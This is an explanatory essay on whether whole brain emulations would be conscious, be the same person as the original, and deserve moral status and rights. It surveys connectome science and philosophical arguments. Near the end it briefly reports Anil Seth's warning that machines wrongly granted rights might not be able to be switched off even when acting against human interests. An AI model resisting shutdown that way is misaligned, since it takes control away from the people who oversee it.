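# Do whole brain emulations deserve moral status and rights?

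## What a brain emulation is and what moral status would mean

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain, and attempts with a worm that has 302 neurons still fall short, but people have argued about the idea for decades. Making an emulation of a living or preserved person is usually called "uploading," and some people hope to outlive their bodies this way. Others worry about the emulation itself, because it is unclear whether it would be somebody whom people could wrong or only an elaborate program.

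Most of the ethical literature starts from a definition by the philosopher Anders Sandberg. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he writes that the idea is to "take a particular brain, scan its structure in detail at some ...", and write a software model so faithful to the brain's physiology that, on suitable hardware, it has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original. An emulation therefore always starts from some individual's brain, and it copies the way the parts of that brain act on one another.

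### From brain to program

Scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A laboratory treats the dead tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, cuts it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. The images are detailed enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neuron connects to which.

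A connectome has to be turned into a working model before a computer can run it. Electron microscopy leaves out most of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires, so modellers have to supply it. They choose equations for the neurons, from simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold to detailed models that follow the ion channels in the cell membrane. They set the numbers in those equations from recordings of living brains when these are available, and otherwise infer the numbers from structure. A computer then runs the whole network forward in small time steps, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out commands. Even the length of the step is a compromise. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving it typically doubles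 the computation, but too long a step makes neurons fire in artificial unison.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that set the terms for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which is only a simulation. It may capture the person's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The case for caring about emulations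 rests on the similarity of their internal processes to those of a brain, not on their sounding human.

### What has to be true for it to work

Sandberg acknowledged that the project relies on several philosophical and empirical assumptions, which Chomanski (2022) quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Physicalism is the thesis that the mind depends entirely on physical facts. Computability is the assumption that a computer can calculate what the brain does. Scale separation is the assumption that the details below some level, perhaps that of cells and synapses or of particular molecules, don't matter. A scanner must also be able to detect everything that matters at that level.

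The list also includes functionalism, a claim about minds in general. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by damage, interacts with beliefs and desires, and leads to wincing and avoidance. If that is right, the same mind could run on neurons, silicon or some other material. This is called substrate independence.

Its main rival in this debate is biological naturalism, the view that consciousness (having experiences) depends on particular biological processes. On this view, a computer running a model of those processes would reproduce their pattern but not their power to cause experience.

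If computability or scale separation is false, the emulation won't work, and its makers will probably notice because it will behave wrongly. If only functionalism is false, it might behave perfectly and feel nothing. An intermediate possibility is that consciousness may require more detail than the right behaviour does. Chomanski reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation would need much finer detail to be conscious than its proponents suppose.

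Zanichelli and colleagues call it a central unresolved question which biological details an emulation needs, even just to reproduce behaviour. The candidates include glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the many chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. Sandberg thought researchers would find out by trying.

Finding out requires a way to tell a good copy from a bad one. Linssen and Koene, who both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes emulation research, define "fidelity" as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's. They propose two sets of tests. The first compares the emulated network with the biological original on how often neurons fire, how their firing correlates, and how the network responds to a stimulus. The second consists of standard neuropsychological tests of memory,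 language, planning and motor skill, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should perform as the original person would, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should be dyslexic. They would give the tests right after the upload, because a new kind of life is likely to change anyone's personality.

Personal memories matter because small errors could damage them. If synapses store memories, a tracing program that misses some synapses could leave the emulation with something like amnesia. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, which seems right. Such tests are even less able to settle whether the emulation has experiences, because they all measure activity or behaviour.

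### Where the science stands in 2026

How far researchers have got depends very much on the animal. The figures below come mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, first published in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain, 166,000 with the nerve cord | Whole female brain; whole male central nervous system |
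| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, still in proofreading |
| Human | Tens of billions | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread |

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still cannot emulate the animal on a computer. BAAIWorm, an ambitious model from 2024, includes 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical, but not its other behaviour. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Direct evidence comes from experiments that activated worm neurons and tracked how the others responded. The signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside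 their synapses.

Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections directly from the connectome, adjusting only one free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. The simulated neurons were crude and stayed silent unless stimulated, and the model left out nearly all the slower chemistry. It still got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. (This summary comes from the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which Shiu co-authored.) In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date.

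Mammals are much further off. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers estimate a full mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years, and current projects aim at 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm diagram to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At that price a mouse connectome would still cost around $7 billion, and mouse neurons are harder to trace. Some simulations approach the human brain in size, but they serve as hardware tests and use simplified neurons without a human wiring diagram, since none exists yet.

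In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems drew attention with a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had "uploaded" a fly.

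Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body. Virtual sugar or dust activates the sensory neurons that respond to sugar or dust in a real fly, and the brain model computes the resulting neural activity. Software then reads a handful of the fly's thousand or so descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "go faster". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. A model of the visual system also feeds into the brain model, but the company says its contribution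 is so far somewhat "decorative".

Critics focused on those leg controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the walking and grooming come from the body model, with the connectome acting as a switch, and that a body this capable can make almost any input look like behaviour. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, a brain preservation advocate and an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

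In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues made the general point with an absurd model. They attached the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate worm motor signals into leg movements. The model walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

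Eon's fly is only partly comparable to the sphinx. The sphinx's trained translator produced all of its behavior, whereas Eon's fly takes its commands from neurons that experiments have linked to turning, feeding and grooming, and the brain model had passed its own tests before anyone gave it a body. Eon's demonstration therefore showed that a model built from a wiring diagram can steer a body through a short series of actions in response to its surroundings, but not that the activity inside matches a living fly's or that the model contains anything a particular fly had learned. Eon Systems warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough.

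### Moral status, persons and legal persons

Suppose the science does get there, with a human brain. To ask what people would owe the result takes a few more terms.

Sentience is narrower than consciousness and means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or relief. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while smashing a laptop wrongs at most its owner. Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, add the weaker notion of moral consideration, which a system merits if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient.

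A person, in the moral sense, is a being with the full moral status of an adult human. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties. Legal personhood and moral status often do not go together. Companies are legal persons, though hardly anyone thinks they can be hurt, while mice generally are not, though many people think they have moral status.

People disagree about what gives a being moral status. Linssen and Koene mention consciousness, self-awareness, the capacity to act on one's own motives and the ability to understand oneself as a continuing subject of experience. A faithful human emulation would pass every outward test for most of these, which is why much of the argument is about whether it would be conscious.

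### Four questions that people run together

"Should uploads have rights?" sounds like one question, but there are at least four in it.

Whether an emulation would be conscious is a question about the nature of minds, and the answer does not depend on anyone's ethics. To decide whether it would have moral status, one also needs an ethical view about what moral status requires. For example, a being that saw colours and heard sounds but never felt anything as good or bad would be conscious without being sentient, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could wrong it.

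Whether an emulation would be the same person as the original matters enormously to somebody deciding whether to be scanned. Catherine Liang, another of the MIT researchers, speaks of catastrophic risk if the process only copies consciousness while the original person dies. But the question of identity has little bearing on how to treat the emulation. Two emulations from a single scan might both be persons with full moral standing even if neither is the person who was scanned.

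Equal moral status need not mean identical rights, because emulations would face dangers that other people don't. Others could copy, edit or erase them in an instant. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, which reports on Sandberg's thinking, raises the question of whether a human emulation would have a right to run in real time, so that it could keep up a conversation with people outside the computer. An emulated mouse might need protection from pain as much as a human emulation does, but have no use for a right to run in real time.

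## The case that an emulation would be a person

An emulation could behave exactly like a person and still feel nothing, so people who think it would have experiences need an argument that doesn't rest on behaviour. The best-known one comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines turning a living brain into a machine one neuron at a time and asks when its owner would stop having experiences, and much of the case for emulations' rights depends on the answer.

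### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes tiny robots replacing the neurons in a brain one by one. Each robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns how the neuron responds to its inputs, and then takes over its job. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that even a procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second.

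Chalmers assumes that each replacement sends its neighbours the same signals that the old neuron would have sent, so the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the patient's behaviour doesn't change. Asked "Are you conscious?", the patient will say "yes" at the start, halfway through, and when no biological neurons remain. During the replacement, the patient's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade, or stay.

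If consciousness vanishes suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, perhaps number 43 billion and one, takes the patient from full human experience to none. Chalmers asks what would happen if the robots replaced that neuron in ten smaller pieces. Either consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or one piece would make all the difference, and the robots could divide that piece again. Eventually, either consciousness fades or its presence depends on a tiny part of a single cell. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) adds the reasons Chalmers gave in 1996, that such a break would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature and that its location would be arbitrary.

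Gradual fading is harder to accept when one pictures someone partway through it, even though it sounds more natural than a sudden loss of consciousness. In Chalmers's example, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game, and Joe is his counterpart with half the neurons replaced. If consciousness fades, Joe might see the bright red and yellow uniforms as pale pink and muddy brown, and hear the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe will insist that the colours are dazzling, because his brain produces the same words as Dave's. He won't notice anything wrong either, because brains notice things by passing signals, and the signals haven't changed. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational, properly functioning being could be so wrong about its own experience.

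That leaves the third possibility, that consciousness stays throughout. Chalmers takes this as support for functionalism. He thinks a simulation of consciousness would really be conscious, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

Even if this argument is right, it only covers machines that duplicate what neurons do, and Chalmers assumes that a computer can do this. To get from artificial neurons in a skull to a program on a computer, he imagines the robots sending the processing to a computer by radio. Supporters of some theories, such as integrated information theory, think consciousness could be lost at this step.

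### Two ways to resist

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this perhaps the strongest argument for substrate independence, but tries to avoid its conclusion. He starts from the view that consciousness is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H2O. What counts as a brain is vague. Joe clearly has a brain when one neuron is artificial and clearly doesn't when all 86 billion are, but somewhere in between there is no definite answer. If consciousness is brain activity, then in the middle of the series it is also indefinite whether Joe is having Dave's full, vivid experience. But Joe is never definitely having a dim one. So nobody ever has a faded experience and misdescribes it, and on many theories of vagueness there is no particular neuron at which experience stops.

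Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that consciousness can't have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved in small steps from single-celled life, which makes it hard to believe that it has a sharp boundary.

Philosophers who hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover would have to accept that one neuron makes the difference. Mogensen offers them an analogy. If someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, an experience might stay vivid while whatever carries it wears out.

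The difficulty comes if the robots start with the neurons that handle vision. Once those are all silicon, someone who thinks consciousness requires biology would seem to have to say that Joe still hears the crowd but sees nothing, and doesn't notice. Chalmers calls this kind of result absurd. Mogensen avoids it by assuming that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of a single brain-wide pattern, so that Joe has either the whole experience or none of it. He admits that this is the greatest weakness of his reply.

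Chalmers accepts a similar view of how experiences fit together, so the assumption isn't far-fetched. If it is false, and the conscious experiences from each sense arise in their own part of the brain, then the areas responsible for introspection might often miss some of them, which would be a problem for Chalmers too. In a disorder called Anton syndrome, people blinded by brain damage even insist that they can see.

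The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and David Udell have a simpler and probably more damaging objection. If one part of the brain monitors the others and queries the region responsible for thirst, the chips there will return the same answer that neurons would have, because the robots designed them to. The patient will therefore report feeling thirsty whether or not there is any thirst. Anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious already thinks that a patient with a fully replaced brain would describe experiences they don't have, so they have little reason to trust the reports of a patient whose brain is half replaced.

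A defender of Chalmers could say that the argument doesn't require trusting Joe's reports, only finding it incredible that a healthy mind could be so badly mistaken. But the sceptic has already accepted something at least as strange at the end of the series, so has no obvious reason to reject a milder case in the middle. Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did. He may well be right about what people would believe, but the friends would behave that way whether or not their consciousness had faded.

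So the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who is confident that only neurons can produce consciousness. But Chalmers also makes a more modest point, that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either. He sees no principled difference between them that would explain why only one of them can, though biological naturalists such as John Searle disagree. For someone without a settled view, this seems a fair reason to think a perfect functional duplicate would probably be conscious, though it falls some way short of proof.

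### From consciousness to moral status

If an emulation would be conscious, its moral status looks much easier to establish. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue from only two premises. The first is that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must account for it. The second is that there could be artificial beings with no such difference from humans. It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve the same moral consideration as humans.

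Rejecting the first premise would make ethics arbitrary, so the dispute is over the second, especially which differences are relevant. A follower of Kant might look for the ability to reason, and a utilitarian for the capacity for pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties matter directly. Being made of silicon would count against someone only if it changed how they thought, felt or related to others. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status fit this rule. A religious believer might reply that God gives humans a higher status than machines with identical minds. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that a god who did so would be morally deficient.

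They deliberately conclude only that such beings are possible, not that any particular technology would produce one. But a faithful emulation of an adult human is about as strong a candidate as there could be, because its makers would copy a human psychology instead of inventing one. Anyone who wants to give it a lower status has to say what difference between it and a human justifies that.

One suggested difference between an emulation and a human is that an emulation can be copied, and losing something with a backup seems less serious than losing a unique human life. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that people could build artificial beings as unique and fragile as humans. This rescues their argument, but it doesn't help much with an ordinary emulation, which is a file and so can be copied. They also reply that copying may affect how bad it is to lose one copy but gives no general reason to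 value artificial lives less, which is more useful here.

They also offer a moral version of the gradual replacement argument. An artificial limb doesn't lower anyone's moral status, and neither would an artificial brain part that contributed exactly what the old part did to its owner's psychology. Repeating the operation could turn a human with rights into a wholly artificial being with the same rights. But "psychology" here includes conscious experience, so the argument can't reassure anyone who doubts that emulations would be conscious, and the doubts about Chalmers's argument apply here too.

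In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose two principles based on similar ideas. Both apply to two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under substrate non-discrimination, the two have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on, and under ontogeny non-discrimination, if they differ only in how they came to exist. The case for an emulation's moral status needs both, because an emulation would run on a computer and would come from a scan instead of a birth.

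Bostrom and Shulman allow two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argues that relationships can raise a being's status, which is why babies and pets count for more than their capacities alone would justify. Shelly Kagan argues that what a being could easily have been also matters. On his view, a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced that human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities.

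Neither exception seems to weaken the case for a faithful emulation of an adult. Warren accepts that the right psychological capacities are enough for moral status, whatever a being's relationships. Kagan's idea might even strengthen the case for an emulation that came out damaged, since a slightly better scan would have produced a person with ordinary abilities.

Equal status also allows unequal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a doctor who saves a younger patient over an older one because the younger has more to gain, and they would allow some legal limits on copies for practical reasons. The principles can't settle whether an emulation is conscious, because they apply only to beings that already share the same experience. Bostrom and Shulman state that sufficiently faithful human emulations would be conscious, but they refer readers to Chalmers for supporting arguments,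 so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Would the emulation be the same person?

Someone about to have their brain scanned would also want to know whether they will wake up afterwards. Chalmers describes a case in which a harmless scan of Dave produces DigiDave, a conscious emulation, while the original body, BioDave, walks away. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The pessimistic argument is that if DigiDave isn't Dave when BioDave lives, destroying the body during the scan wouldn't make DigiDave Dave, so destructive uploading is a way of dying.

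The optimistic argument uses gradual replacement again. Surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single replacement kills him, so Dave apparently survives to the end. The surgeons could also do this faster, over hours, then minutes, then seconds. If no increase in speed turns survival into death, Dave should also survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

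The two arguments can't both be right, and Chalmers isn't sure which one fails. An optimist can say that Dave splits in two, like an amoeba, and survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being strictly identical to either. Chalmers draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that this kind of survival matters more than identity. A pessimist can say that a person survives gradual replacement because of the half-replaced stages, and doesn't survive if they are skipped. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan, though he would happily upload gradually.

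The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more doubtful about scanning. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that the person would have to move from the brain to the computer instantly, without passing through the space between, which is "oddly discontinuous". Objects don't normally travel like that, so what arrives in the computer looks much more like a copy.

Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement involves jumps as well. An artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the real one, so it takes over from between 10 and 100 microns away. Over a whole brain, they say, these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres, so a jump of a few metres across a room can hardly matter. The sum is somewhat misleading, since no single neuron's function moves more than 100 microns. But they also ask what distance would be too far, or what speed of replacement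 too fast, when every version of the procedure could end with the same machine down to the last atom. Any cutoff looks arbitrary. They conclude that either both methods preserve the person or neither does, which leaves open the possibility that neither does.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Clas Weber argues that people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying, a view Wiley and Koene reject. Weber's reason is immanent causation, roughly the way a thing's earlier states bring about its later ones. During gradual replacement, the brain keeps running and producing its own next state, whereas in scanning and copying, it stops and somebody builds a new system from a record of it. If survival depends on that kind of history, someone could survive the process that made one machine but not the process that made an identical one.

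It is not odd for history to matter in this way, as *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) shows by comparing books with paintings. Little is lost when a novelist's manuscript burns if a good copy exists, but when a canvas burns, the painting is gone. Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is like the novel, a piece of information that can exist in many places at once. Anyone who wants to survive a scan therefore has to accept that a hundred of them could exist, all equally genuine. Most theories of personal identity treat the mind as more like the canvas.

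### The advocates of brain preservation

Kenneth Hayworth, the brain preservation advocate who urged caution on Eon Systems, accepts this cheerfully. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth 2010) begins with a real operation for aneurysms deep in the brain. Surgeons cool the patient to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the heart for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating entirely, yet hundreds of patients have gone on to live normal lives. Hayworth imagines a man who refuses the operation because he believes his self would not survive this interruption, and who then dies of the aneurysm. In Hayworth's view, bad philosophy killed him, and our grandchildren will say the same of people who could have had their brains preserved for uploading and declined.

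Hayworth bases his positive case on a distinction between two selves. The "point of view" self is what someone experiences from moment to moment. The "memory" self is everything a lifetime has built into the brain's connections, including recollections, skills and ways of seeing. He thinks only the memory self makes anyone a particular person, and that the feeling of a unique inner "me" is a useful illusion. If he is right, every upload with the same memories is the same person, even if there is more than one.

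The operation shows that people can survive a complete pause in brain activity, which counts against the view that survival requires an unbroken stream of consciousness. But the patients wake up with the same brains, so the operation doesn't show that they would survive as a reconstruction in another material. To argue that they would, Hayworth needs the claim about memory, which his critics deny.

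Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, has made a similar case more recently. His idea, according to the notes for the podcast episode *To sidestep death, preserve your connectome, with Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston*, is that you continue to exist for as long as your connectome does. In its summary of his book *The Future Loves You*, Penguin compares people who think death gives life meaning to the surgeons who once thought pain was good for patients.

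A preserved connectome might not hold everything an emulation needs, since researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years without producing a working emulation of it. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* covers Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey of 312 fellow neuroscientists, who largely agreed that memories have a lasting physical basis but not on what it is. The Cryonics Society reports that he cites neuroscientists' median estimate of a 40 percent chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain.

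### What philosophers and practitioners think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question on whether uploading, or replacing a brain with a digital emulation, would be survival or death. Twice as many chose death as survival. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains for possible revival, take the opposite view. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them to fill in a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did.

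| Question | Number answering | Survival or revival | Death or not revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers on uploading, 2020 | 1,017 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Philosophers on a teletransporter that uses new matter, 2020 | 1,576 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Biostasis practitioners on emulation, 2025 | 22 | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Of the 22 practitioners, 13 mostly or fully expected that emulation would count as revival and let their experience continue, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. The sample is tiny, and many of the people in it have devoted years to the field. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

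Philosophers were noticeably more pessimistic about surviving uploading than about surviving a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a flesh-and-blood duplicate elsewhere. There is little doubt that the duplicate would be conscious, so the difference suggests that some of those who answered "death" for uploading were worried that nobody would be conscious afterwards, not that the upload would be a different person. The comparison is rough because fewer philosophers answered the uploading question.

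Philosophers' answers also vary with their views about identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 version of the survey, those who explained identity by psychology favoured the view that a person survives the teletransporter by 67 percent to 22, while those who explained it by biology favoured the view that the person dies by 70 percent to 12.

Asking emulations whether they are people won't settle the question. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic about it afterwards.

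### What DigiDave is owed

Even if the pessimists are right and Dave dies in the scanner, DigiDave could still be a person, though a different one from Dave. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, being created as a copy doesn't lower DigiDave's status, and if the scan wronged anyone, it wronged Dave. A philosopher could therefore answer "death" to the PhilPapers question and still think it would be wrong to torture DigiDave.

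Whether an emulation is the same person as the original does affect a narrower set of claims, such as claims to property. Chalmers writes that DigiDave, the upload, "presumably has some rights", but that it is natural to think only BioDave, the biological original, keeps Dave's possessions and friends. Those belong to Dave in particular, so DigiDave can inherit them only if he is Dave, or if Dave at least survived as him. If Dave survived as both, two people have a claim to the same house, and Chalmers concedes that it becomes uncomfortable to say whether their rights are equal.

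## Doubts that emulations would be conscious, and how to act on them

Most of the moral claims DigiDave could make depend on his being conscious, and several philosophers and neuroscientists think he wouldn't be, however good the scan. They give different reasons, which would rule out consciousness in different kinds of machines.

### Searle's water pipes

John Searle gave the classic version of the doubt in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined sitting in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and get back sensible answers, but Searle doesn't understand a word of either. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

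Some critics replied that Searle should have considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is more or less what an emulation would do. In response, Searle imagined the man in the room operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and the flow of water produces an answer in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes reproduce the form of the neurons' activity, he said, but not the brain's causal powers, meaning its ability to produce mental states.

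People have never encountered anything like a plumbing system as complex as a brain, so their intuitions about one are probably unreliable. Searle also never identified the causal powers in question. He left that to neurobiology and allowed that a machine made of other materials might have them. His example is a good reason not to assume that the right pattern is enough, but it gives little reason to think that it isn't.

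### Seth on consciousness and life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) tries to identify what emulations might lack that conscious brains have. He first argues that brains don't separate software from hardware as computers do. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals between neurons by passing through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, which makes it hard to separate signalling from self-maintenance.

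These facts are a problem for Chalmers's robots, which have to replace real neurons in a living head, but they seem less of a problem for an emulation. A modeller can add simulated nitric oxide and metabolism, though this takes more computing power. If an emulation behaved faithfully, its modellers would already have solved the problem.

The other half of Seth's case would apply even then. On his account, the brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses as new signals arrive. Some of the guesses concern the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. Regulation also occurs in every living cell, which continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary, as no computer does. He suspects that experience depends on this self-maintenance, so a conscious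 machine would have to be in some sense alive, though not necessarily made of carbon. Simulating the process wouldn't help, because a program that models a cell's upkeep doesn't maintain anything, and the hardware is in the same condition whether the simulated cell lives or dies.

In his prize-winning essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth makes the case to a wider audience. He warns that people who mistakenly gave machines rights might be unable to turn them off, even when the machines acted against human interests.

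Seth says he may be entirely wrong. Human emotions are plausibly the way they are because humans have bodies to regulate, but it is a much bigger step to say that nothing without a metabolism could feel anything. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, regards Seth's approach as indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, life would be the wrong criterion for consciousness.

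### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a more exact verdict on emulations, and being alive doesn't matter in itself under the theory. It starts from features that every experience supposedly has. One is unity: seeing the word "honeymoon" is a single experience, not separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". Its supporters then work out which physical systems could have matching features. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation.

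1. Divide the system into units that can each be on or off. By setting the units and watching what happens, find the probability that each state of the whole leads to each other state.
2. Choose a group of units. Work out how far its present state narrows down its own previous state and its own next state, ignoring effects on anything outside the group.
3. Cut the group at its weakest point and calculate again. What the cut destroys is the group's integrated information, written φ. If the cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the group is only a collection of parts.
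4. Compare overlapping groups, at finer and coarser scales. Only the group with the most φ counts as a conscious entity, called a complex, and the groups that overlap with it have no experience of their own.
5. Inside the complex, find what each subset of units causes and is caused by, and how these causes and effects overlap. Adding up their contributions gives Φ, the quantity of consciousness, while the structure they form is what the experience is like.

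For example, two switches are integrated if each copies the other's last position, because cutting a wire between them leaves one with nothing to set its next position. If each switch keeps its own position instead, there is no connection to cut, and the pair has no φ.

This calculation depends entirely on which parts of a system physically affect which others, so two machines can do the same job and have different scores. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small circuits that could each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. They respond identically to every input, but their internal causal structures differ, and according to the theory so would any experience they had. A network without feedback, whose signals only run forwards, scores zero. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that such a network can match the behaviour of any network with feedback,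 at least for a limited time. IIT therefore implies that a large enough network without feedback could pass for a human and feel nothing.

An emulation models the brain's neurons and all their feedback, not just its behaviour, but Tononi and Koch still deny that it would be conscious, because the brain is real and the simulated brain is virtual. They think a computer model of a conscious brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as a model of a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. In their view, only the machine's physical components have real causal power, so Φ has to be calculated for those components. Each transistor takes its input from only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would break up into a great many tiny complexes, each with very little Φ and each lasting about as long as a tick of the computer's clock.

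Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say that the verdict holds regardless of the software. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critique of the theory's stance on machines, likewise points out that under the theory even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not change the result. A computer running DigiDave would therefore be, according to the theory, no more conscious than the same computer running a spreadsheet.

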